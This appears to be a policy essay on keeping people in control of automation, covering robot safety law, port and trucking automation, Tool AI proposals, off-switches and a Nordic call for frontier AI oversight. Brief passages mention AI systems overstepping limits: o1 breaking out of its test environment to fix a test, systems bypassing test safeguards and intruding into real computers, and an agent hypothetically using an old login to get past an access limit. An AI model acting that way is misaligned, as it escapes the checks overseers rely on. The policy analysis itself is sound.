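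The unions' complaint about a two-year gap is weaker than it looks, because the postponed AI Act duties would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 either. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (EUROGIP, 2026) also notes that existing safety requirements continue to apply. The unions have a stronger case about 2028 itself. The AI Act's duties would have started automatically on a fixed date, while the new ones depend on the Commission finishing its work, and either the Parliament or the member states can object to the result. The Commission has already missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. Lawmakers sensibly wanted to avoid two assessments of one robot, but they could have kept the AI Act's duties as a fallback in case the replacement is late.

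### Robots that learn and robots that balance

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported testing its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) ("Google tests humanoid robot in Mercedes-Benz factories"). The robot corrected some of its own mistakes. Human technicians kept the more complex assembly work, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) ("Google robots do more than 200 tasks").

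This is a considerable achievement for a general-purpose robot, but at a 4% failure rate, somebody would have to find and correct about twenty failures in a shift of 500 attempts. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the last 4% to be difficult. As the robot improves, the person who checks its trays will have fewer failures to find and will probably pay less attention.

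A robot can also sort brackets well without being safe. DeepMind says the robot's rate of finishing tasks safely with people nearby rose by 43%, but readers can't tell from that increase how often it still fails. In the company's tests, the system resisted about 99% of attempts to trick it into dangerous actions with disguised instructions. One failure in a hundred attempts would be far too many for a function that protects people from injury. Running the model on cloud servers also adds a delay. In the earlier calculation, an extra half-second of reaction time would lengthen the separation distance by 1.3 metres. A factory therefore needs a separate, local system that can stop the robot regardless of the model's output.

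Stopping safely is harder for a robot that has to balance. When a conventional arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot needs continuous control to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person the stop should protect. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone standing 1.5 metres away by falling over, even though that person is outside the 1.09 metres calculated for the arm.

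The Machinery Regulation normally requires a stopped machine to lose power, but permits a monitored stop with the power on where operation requires it. It also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid robot might crouch or sit before it switches off. Engineers then have to make sure the robot can complete this movement even when a balance fault caused the stop.

No finished international standard explains how to do this. The scope of ISO 10218's second part, set out in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes the hazards that arise when a robot moves on a mobile platform. BSI, the British standards body, found that the standards for driverless trucks did not cover self-balancing machines. A working group began drafting a new standard in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part.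 By June 2026 the text, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft, with wider consultation and voting still to come. Its first part covers the robot itself, so integrators may have to wait longer for detailed guidance on whole installations.

Novanta says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That makes sense while designs are changing quickly, but it leaves much of the judgement to the manufacturer and the person who assesses the installation. For now, a cautious factory operator can put a humanoid behind a fence and wait for it to stop before anyone opens the gate, but would then lose much of the benefit of a robot shaped to work where people do.

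## Dockworkers, drivers and rules that keep a person at the controls

Robot safety standards leave management to decide whether a machine takes over a task, but a union shares that decision on the docks of the US East and Gulf coasts. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, shut down container shipping for three days in October 2024. In March 2025 it signed a contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for port employers and shipping lines. The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

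### What the dock contract allows

USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, but it defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". So the contract probably still allows a crane that restacks containers by itself all night if a person lands the last one on a truck. It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload vessels.

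Washington state uses a broader definition in a 2026 law that permanently bars its ports from spending public money on automated cargo equipment. Chirls reports in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation* that the law covers equipment that people operate or monitor remotely, even if they can intervene. A yard crane with a remote operator could therefore count as automated in Seattle but not as "fully automated" in Norfolk, Virginia.

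An East or Gulf Coast employer that wants other new technology has to complete a procedure before buying it.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Local talks, after written notice of the technology, its effects and the proposed staffing | The employer and the local union branches | 120 days from the notice |
| Approval of any local agreement | The two heads of a joint technology committee, one from each side | 30 days |
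| No local agreement | The committee, with three members from each side | 30 days |
| No agreement in the committee | An arbitrator, whose decision is binding | 30 days to begin; a ruling within 30 days of the end |

Until the procedure ends, the employer may demonstrate the equipment for about a month but may not put it into service. The union can delay a semi-automated crane for more than six months and bargain over who will run it, but it has no final veto. The contract gives the arbitrator little guidance on how to weigh jobs against productivity, since its principles call for both. The employer can skip the procedure for minor changes that don't affect jobs or working hours if both heads of the committee agree.

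The union can also demand an audit by an outsider both sides choose. An employer that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour despite the contract's general ban on strikes.

The hardest bargaining concerned rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle the yard and stack containers in dense blocks. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, these cranes travel part of the way without human input, and workers use video to lift and place the containers. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, this lets the employer assign several cranes to one person.

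For cranes that enter service after the signing, the contract requires a union operator to have control of the cargo's movements when the crane serves a ship or a truck. The operator may work remotely. The terminal must have at least one operator per crane whenever it serves ships and trucks at the same time, while local talks determine staffing for ships alone. Cranes already in service keep their existing staffing. Before the text was public, Labor Notes reported that the extra jobs would extend to existing sites, but the printed contract does not require this.

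The rule on control creates a human decision point because a person must be able to direct the container as it comes down beside a truck driver. The rule on numbers only requires someone to be there, but it also affects how well that person can decide, since an operator with four cranes and a queue of trucks at each has a reason to hurry.

### The cranes at Norfolk

The ILA soon accused the Port of Virginia of ignoring the procedure. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, it alleged that members had found semi-automated cranes being installed at Norfolk International Terminals that April without notice. WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025) reports that the terminal operator had answered the union's earlier grievances by saying it could not comply because the Virginia Port Authority was buying and installing the equipment. The authority had created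 the operator because state law prevents state agencies from bargaining with unions. The contract bound the operator, but the authority denied that it was bound too.

A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, largely on technical grounds, as Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The union may refile it, and the dismissal did not settle whether the operator had broken the contract. The authority has continued to add cranes, announcing six more in a November 2026 press release carried in The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). It plans to have 36 on that berth by spring 2027, at a cost of nearly $150 million.

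The authority bought the cranes in 2023, before the current contract took effect. Once a port has paid for equipment, the union can still bargain over staffing but has little chance of changing the design. The contract's daily penalty would also have been a weak deterrent, since a full year of it comes to $3.65 million, about 2% of the price of the cranes. A refusal to work would cost a port far more. A future contract could require port authorities that buy equipment for an operator to accept the same procedure, though Virginia's law might prevent its authority from signing.

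### Jobs, density and speed

The union bases its case partly on experience. In the early 2000s, employers had to give 120 days' notice of new equipment but could then introduce whatever they wanted. According to FreshFruitPortal's *ILA Executive VP defends union's fight against automation* (2024), Dennis Daggett, a senior union officer, argues that employers used this freedom to install semi-automated cranes at the expense of members' jobs. He says that 95% of the work these cranes do is fully automated. He also warns that a cyberattack or a software fault could halt a port. That risk is real, but an operator in a control room would depend on the same network, so a manual control on the crane would be better protection.

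Employers replied that they wanted to increase capacity, not cut jobs. Neither side conceded much in the statements quoted in FreshFruitPortal's *ILA halts negotiations with USMX over automation* (2024). The union wanted a human "at the helm", while USMX complained that the union would restrict technology some ports had used for nearly two decades. Port operators also argue that US ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025).

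Independent evidence gives that comparison limited support. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In 2018, people in the industry surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that automation had cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but reduced productivity by 7% to 15%. The technology has improved since. Asian ports took 13 of the top 20 places in the World Bank's 2023 port performance index, but they differ from American ports in many ways besides automation. Chirls attributes the poor results of US ports to congestion and bottlenecks on land as well as to labour constraints.

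Employers may still be right about density. Gantry cranes can pack more containers into each acre, which is valuable to a port that cannot expand, even if ships leave no sooner. The union says modern equipment with human operators could achieve the same density. An appendix to the contract supports this by describing operators who work with two-inch gaps between containers, aided by cameras and anti-sway controls. Neither side has published a comparison of the two methods at the same terminal. Such a comparison would help an arbitrator more than rankings of whole ports.

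The evidence on jobs comes mostly from employers and unions. In 2022 a study for West Coast employers found that paid dockworker hours had grown by 31.5% at two automated terminals in Southern California, against 13.9% at the others. A study for the dockworkers' union estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the same terminals. Both findings could be true, because a terminal that attracts more cargo can need more hours in total but fewer for each container. Whether workers gain or lose then depends on whether that cargo is new or would otherwise have gone to a neighboring terminal.

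### From vetoed bills to driverless trucks

In California, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, wanted a simpler rule that would require a trained safety operator in every self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) on public roads. The legislature passed a bill to do this, AB 316, in 2023. Under the bill, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would have reported on safety and employment after several years so that legislators could decide whether to keep the rule. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the DMV already had enough authority, and asked the state's labour agency to study how to soften job losses. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

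The bill would have determined what the DMV could later allow, but it would not have removed anyone from a cab, because the department already barred autonomous trucks of that size from public roads, with or without a driver. Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026) ("California authorised testing and commercial deployment of autonomous trucks") describes the consultation that followed the first veto and led to new rules on 28 April 2026.

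Under those rules, a company has to test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver on board and another 500,000 without one before it can operate them commercially. At least 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the trucks still cannot carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. California does not permanently require a person on board, but if a company's vehicles perform badly, the DMV can require one again, reduce the fleet, or restrict its routes or hours.

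Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the first permits went to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed. Repeal alone would restore the old ban, which is stricter than the requirement for an on-board operator that the union had sought. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that at least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company said in September it was on track to begin driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026 and that its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough, was 93% complete.

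### What a remote assistant decides

A truck with nobody in the cab may still have a person driving or assisting it remotely. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes these two jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time and needs a licence for that class of vehicle. A remote assistant does not drive, but can give the vehicle information or advice, revise its goals, or command it to stop safely.

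For example, a truck reaches roadworks where a worker is waving traffic into the oncoming lane. The truck detects the cones, slows down and stops by itself. It then sends its camera images to an assistant and requests permission to cross the line. The assistant checks the worker's signals and approves a path. The truck still controls when it moves and how it steers, and should brake if someone steps out. If the assistant does not answer, the truck stays where it is and may block the road.

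The assistant cannot help with a sudden danger. At 55 miles per hour, a truck travels about 250 metres in the ten seconds a person might take to study the images and reply. The vehicle must therefore respond on its own to a car that cuts in or a tyre on the road. It also has to detect when it needs help, so the software controls whether the human decision point occurs.

Two robotaxi incidents show how this can fail. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over without waiting for a person's approval and dragged her 20 feet. In December 2025, a power cut in the same city disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars requested confirmation before crossing junctions. Waymo said the surge of requests delayed staff responses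 and added to congestion. A company that cuts these staff as its vehicles improve may have too few when hundreds of vehicles request help at once.

California also requires companies to have someone available to talk to police and firefighters. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that companies must respond over a voice link within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes. These requirements do not replace a driver who can look under the vehicle.

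### Does the person make the truck safer?

The Cruise case supports having an on-board operator for safety, since a driver would probably have realised that someone was trapped. A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is evidence against relying on one, because a law can require an operator to be present more easily than it can keep them alert. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian there while its safety operator was watching a video on a phone.

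Neither two anecdotes nor California's mileage requirements can settle the matter. Large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so we would expect an ordinary human driver to have fewer than 0.02 fatal crashes in a million test miles. A company would need at least 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its trucks were no worse. Regulators therefore have to rely on more frequent events. The new rules require companies to report when test drivers take over after a system failure, and when a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. The DMV could ask for a simulation of what would have happened without each takeover. If drivers were still preventing serious crashes, the state would have good reason to keep them.

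The comparison should also include what people do besides driving, such as noticing a loose load. Some of these tasks can be done without a driver. Federal rules require a driver to put warning devices on the road behind a stopped truck, but in 2025 the regulator gave Aurora a temporary exemption to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

A required operator has nothing to do if they neither drive nor take over and someone else can do the remaining tasks. Aurora came close to this in May 2025. Shortly after launching driverless deliveries in Texas, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora said its system would still do all the driving and the observer was not needed for safety. Paccar's caution about a new product was understandable, but a law requiring such an observer in every truck would need a different justification.

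### Does the rule protect the worker?

Preserving employment can justify requiring a human operator in an automated truck, but crash figures are irrelevant to that argument. Supporters would have to show how many drivers would lose work, how quickly, and whether they could find jobs with similar pay. They would also have to show that requiring an operator helps drivers more than spending the same amount on severance pay or retraining. Besides the operator's wage, companies may have to bear the expense of idle trucks. Federal rules limit how long a truck driver may work without rest, and if they apply to the operator, the truck must stop too, which removes much of the benefit of automation. The operator requirement might then save jobs mainly by discouraging companies from buying automated trucks.

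Operators' bargaining power depends on whether the work would stop if they walked out. Labor Notes argues that port employers want automation partly to weaken strikes. A contract that requires a union operator for each crane limits how much automation can do this, even if software does most of the lifting. If Daggett's 95% were a share of operating time, the operator would be busy for three minutes an hour, but the terminal still could not lawfully do without them. This power may last only as long as the contract, especially if the job no longer requires much skill.

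American railways kept firemen on locomotives long after diesel engines had removed the need to shovel coal. The firemen's unions argued that a second person kept a useful lookout, but in 1963 an arbitration board let the railways phase out about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. Dockworkers have shared the gains from technology through royalties instead. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid royalties on containers to compensate for the work that containers eliminated, and the 2025 contract restored full payment on all tonnage. A royalty gives workers income without requiring anyone to sit at controls they don't use, but it doesn't give workers the power to stop the machine.

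AB 316 would have covered safety and employment in one report and left legislators with a single decision about the operator. Separate decisions would be easier to defend. The DMV could end the safety requirement for a particular truck and route once operators no longer prevented harm there, and legislators could decide openly whether, and for how long, companies should still pay for the jobs.

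## Proposals to permit only AI tools that people direct

Some campaigners want to restrict all AI systems that can act alone, take on almost any task and perform as well as an expert. They worry less about a system like a driverless truck, which can cross Texas with nobody in the cab but can only drive. They want people to choose the goals and take the consequential actions, so they prefer Tool AI, which assists people on request and has little or no power to act on its own.

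In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains how governments could steer developers towards AI tools that people direct. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties:

- autonomy, which means carrying out long tasks or taking real-world actions without much supervision;
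- generality, which means handling a wide range of tasks, including some for which nobody trained the system;
- intelligence, which means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

A self-driving car has only autonomy. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, had only generality, because it fell short of experts and needed a person to direct it. AlphaFold matches experts at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. Aguirre counts all of these as tools. A system that is strong in autonomy, generality and expert-level ability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Aguirre wants governments to prevent it until developers can show that people can control it.

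This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its owner uses it for. Warehouse software that dismisses slow pickers without a person deciding would be autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre's scheme would regulate it lightly. Aguirre wants people to keep the important decisions, but would leave inappropriate automation, such as automated court judgments, to existing law and extensions of it. A limit on AGI would therefore not replace the labour laws on dismissal.

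Where a tool does act alone, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Robot engineers already work this way when they design a protective stop to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. For AI, Aguirre hopes developers will prove mathematically that a person can always shut a system down. In 2025 engineers could prove such properties only for fairly short programs, though Aguirre expected AI to extend the method.

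### Liability, licences, computing limits and off-switches

Companies usually pay for harm only if someone proves they were at fault. Aguirre would make the developers and operators of AGI strictly liable, so they would pay even if they had been careful. US law already requires this of companies that transport explosives. A victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

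A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system used little computation or was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. In most cases, the developer would have to give a public agency or an accredited auditor a safety case, the kind of documented argument that driverless truck companies prepare.

Licensing would add decisions by officials before anyone trains or releases the most powerful systems.

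| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
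| Above the computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

If the officials do nothing, the developer of an AGI system has no licence and cannot begin. This default protects the public, but the officials would have to judge a plan for a system that does not yet exist and whose abilities even its developer can only estimate.

The computing limit is a backstop in case a developer or regulator misjudges a system. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, more than anyone had used by March 2025, and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model. The training total includes the computation used by any other model that produced the training data, so a developer could not avoid the cap by training a small model on a giant model's output. The speed limit is meant to help people keep up with the AI they supervise. Aguirre compares supervising a very fast AI to running a company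 in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast as the chief executive. Governments would eventually have to agree on the caps by treaty, because developers could otherwise move abroad.

A fixed cap would soon lose its effect. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could match a model at the cap using about 10²⁵ operations. The cap would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the same limit on capability, and it would then apply to many more companies.

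AI chips could also contain an off-switch. Each chip would run a model for a licensed amount of computation and then need a new licence from a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold the chip. If the governor did nothing, the model would stop, much as a robot stops when a technician lets go of the enabling switch. Several governors could share the power to renew a licence.

An emergency kill switch would be a good way to shut down a whole model, but it might be used too late to prevent a particular harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against AI agents. For example, switching off an agent does not recover money it has already sent.

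### A scenario for 2035

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways*, a scenario for 2035 in which the world has chosen AI tools that people direct. *AI Pathways* describes advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress "without replacing human judgment". Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. The institute presents the scenario as a plausible future for readers to criticise, and does not predict or endorse it.

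Aguirre's essay describes in more detail how institutions might work in such a world. Researchers would choose the questions and use specialised systems to answer parts of them, as biologists do with AlphaFold. People seeking advice would have assistants with a legal duty to put the user's interests first, like a lawyer's duty to a client. A city government could question an AI system that had summarised the views of millions of residents, but officials would still make the decisions.

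The Foresight scenario still includes automated factories. National and regional funds own shares in them, as well as in robot fleets and AI infrastructure, and pay the dividends to citizens, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of the Foresight Institute's launch announcement. If such a fund in a country of ten million people owned a fifth of companies that together made €50 billion in annual profit, and paid out its whole share, each person would receive €1,000 a year. That would help a poor household but would not replace a lost wage.

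Work would therefore still matter, and Aguirre argues on economic grounds that tools would preserve more of it. In modelling by Korinek and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, because workers become more productive at the rest. Past a certain point, AI replaces people entirely and wages collapse, even though output keeps growing. A limit on AGI is meant to stop automation before that point. The model does not show where that point is, and Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years.

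Poverty would still exist in the scenario. Erkers discussed another tension, between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). A society that keeps people in charge of important steps must accept that some will take longer.

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. They chose the interviewees for a project on alternatives to AGI, so this is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. A reader who had polled users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, replied that only one of 39 had voted to ban AI agents. But the poll question implied a permanent ban, whereas Petrini and Erkers's interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as temporary.

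### Looser versions of the idea

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is less demanding than Aguirre's proposal. It states that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so a person could delegate a great deal to an agent and still respect the principle. The declaration does not specify which humans should choose, which leaves unclear whether a warehouse owner may let software dismiss pickers who never agreed to it.

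The declaration's principle on override is more demanding, because it calls for people to have both the authority and the capacity to understand, guide and overrule an AI system. A manager who has the right to reject forty dismissals in a morning, but no time to read them, has the authority without the capacity. The signatories also want operators to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before development if it is not obvious that people could control them. Developers and deployers would be liable for inadequate safety controls, and could not use an AI system to avoid responsibility. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children, would face criminal penalties. The declaration has no legal force, so its effect depends on how legislators act on it.

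Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose an agent preparing a payroll lacks access to one department's files. It should report that the payroll is incomplete, even if it could finish with a login left in an old email.

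That rule would make agents much easier to supervise, because a person would learn about an obstacle before the agent had found a way past it. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also provides no guarantee in Aguirre's sense, because outsiders would need test results to know how often a model obeys it.

The UK government has considered what might happen without such limits. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes two futures in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", people stay in the loop for most tasks, new kinds of job appear and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", companies remove people from the loop, many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

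AI is about equally capable in both futures, so the comparison supports Aguirre's claim that better technology does not by itself determine whether people keep making decisions. It does not support the claim that a legal limit would work. The scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the UK government and include no estimate of how likely each one is.

### Why tools turn into agents

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a world with only tool AIs would not last, because agents are more profitable and become more capable.

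The commercial argument is based on the time people take. Suppose an AI system needs nine hours for a task and a person needs one more hour to check the result. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in about five minutes, but the job still takes more than an hour. A competitor that skips the check works about twelve times as fast. The slowest step limits how much anyone gains by speeding up the others, which engineers call Amdahl's law.

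Competitive pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest where speed earns money, as in financial trading. It is weaker for dismissals, because an employer gains little by dismissing someone an hour sooner, though removing the reviewer would still save wages.

People may also stop adding anything to the AI's work. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which each player could consult a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI experiments fits this pattern.

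Gwern argues that an AI system learns more if it can act, because it can choose which data to examine, run an experiment or search for a missing fact instead of working only with what a person supplies. An agent can also decline to act and do only what a tool does, so in principle it never performs worse.

That reasoning compares performance but omits the harm an agent may do while learning when not to act. A law can reasonably exclude the best-performing product, as laws requiring speed limiters on lorries do. Language models also gain much of their ability from training to predict a fixed body of text, so a system can become very capable before it acts in the world.

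However, Gwern's essay has held up well as a forecast of what companies would build. The Government Office for Science reports that AI has moved from passive chatbots to increasingly autonomous agents. It cites estimates by METR, which tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete alone about half the time. These grew from about four minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The figures apply only to software, and an agent that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. But many users dislike supervising agents and turn off approval requests.

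Even a developer that wants to sell only tools may struggle to do so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that training a system to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Microsoft's rule about failing a task would forbid this behaviour, so it matters whether training can reliably instil such a rule.

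### Where the legal line would fall

A regulator could not classify a system just by looking at the product on sale. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions at an expert level on almost any subject but never acts. A customer could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that carries out whatever commands the chatbot suggests and sends back the results. Aguirre anticipates this by treating a system as passive only if it would remain so after modest changes, and concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

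By that test, many of the leading models of 2026 probably belong in the class that is strong in all three properties. Aguirre wrote the proposal mainly to stop developers from building such systems, but governments that adopted it now would have to license or withdraw products that many businesses rely on. Aguirre had warned that it is very hard to roll back a system once it is in use. The proposal also requires strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. Governments could not recall copies that people already have.

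Another approach would be to allow agents but limit what they can reach. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may take a series of small actions that are each harmless but together do serious damage. No single action is an obvious point for a person to make a decision, and reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The paper cites researchers who see promise in guardrails that people set before deploying the system.

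For example, a company could let an agent read invoices and prepare payments but give it no means of sending money. An inspector could check those permissions far more easily than measure the agent's autonomy, and a person would still decide about each payment run. Rules written in advance produced poor results in Yan's experiment, which suggests that setting such limits well takes skill. Specialists at the company should therefore set them, rather than each employee who uses an agent. The Future of Life Institute reports that Aguirre's later essays also call for external guardrails and limits on access.

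### The cost of waiting

Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would arrive later without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent 1% of those deaths and tools could not, a five-year delay would result in three million more deaths. Nobody knows the true percentage. Aguirre expects society to lose "surprisingly little", because narrow systems can be extremely good at scientific problems and people can combine them. But Aguirre wrote this in early 2025, before agents could work alone on tasks that take a skilled person a full day, so society would probably lose more than it seemed then.

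The case for waiting is that a delay can end, while losing control of a very powerful system might be permanent. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in ten should accept a long delay, but someone who considers it negligible has little reason to accept any.

Liability would let companies weigh part of this risk themselves. It is also Aguirre's answer to the claim that agents will always win in the market. Suppose that letting an agent act without approval earns its developer an extra $100 million a year but creates a 1% annual chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If victims can prove fault in only one case in ten, the developer expects to pay $20 million a year and keeps letting the agent act without approval. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the full $200 million and would do better to put a person back in charge of the risky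 steps.

The incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If this developer is worth $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost falls to $50 million and the agent is profitable again. Making executives personally liable would help, and governments could require insurance. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent the largest risks and relies on licensing for those. Such rules are compatible with Gwern's prediction, which allows that regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents while the commercial pressure continues.

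A temporary limit is easier to defend than a permanent one, but only if people know how it would end. Aguirre would allow AGI after scientists understood it much better and the public had taken part in the decision. The declaration would lift its prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, once there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. Neither proposal explains how to measure public support. Neither sets a date for reviewing the evidence, although California's vetoed bill on driverless trucks did schedule a review. Without a date, a government could leave the limit in place long after the evidence had changed, or lift it early because a rival country seemed to be getting ahead.

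## The Nordic proposal for an international AI institution

If a country limits AI on its own, developers may move abroad or a rival may get ahead. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called on governments, companies and the UN to act together on frontier models, the most advanced AI. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international institution.

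Twenty-two leaders signed, including Støre and Stubb. Some news outlets reported 22 countries, but the list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. Among the countries are Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain and France are absent.

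### What the call asks for

The call's main principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The call cites recent cases in which AI systems bypassed the safeguards on their tests and broke into real computer systems. It makes three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
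2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The call is not binding, and its most important wording is vague. A company can drop a mandatory test from its own protocol whenever it likes, unless a law requires the test. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories, or only publishing a method that governments may use to check one another. The principle describes human oversight in general and does not reserve any particular decision for a person.

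The call also does not ask anyone to slow down. Støre went a little further in the accompanying press release, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* ["President Stubb and Norway's prime minister"], 2026). Someone would need the power to hold back a company that exceeded that pace, and the call does not give anyone that power.

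### The atomic agency as a model

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews. Stubb also prefers a body of that kind within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* ("22 states support the call to keep AI 'under human control'") reports that Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject because those groups are more focused than the UN. The article draws on an interview in Politico.

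The IAEA began work in 1957 under its own statute, a treaty that gives it a separate budget, a director general and a 35-member Board of Governors. It reports to the UN but does not take orders from the UN secretary-general. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, writes safety standards that are mostly advisory, and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

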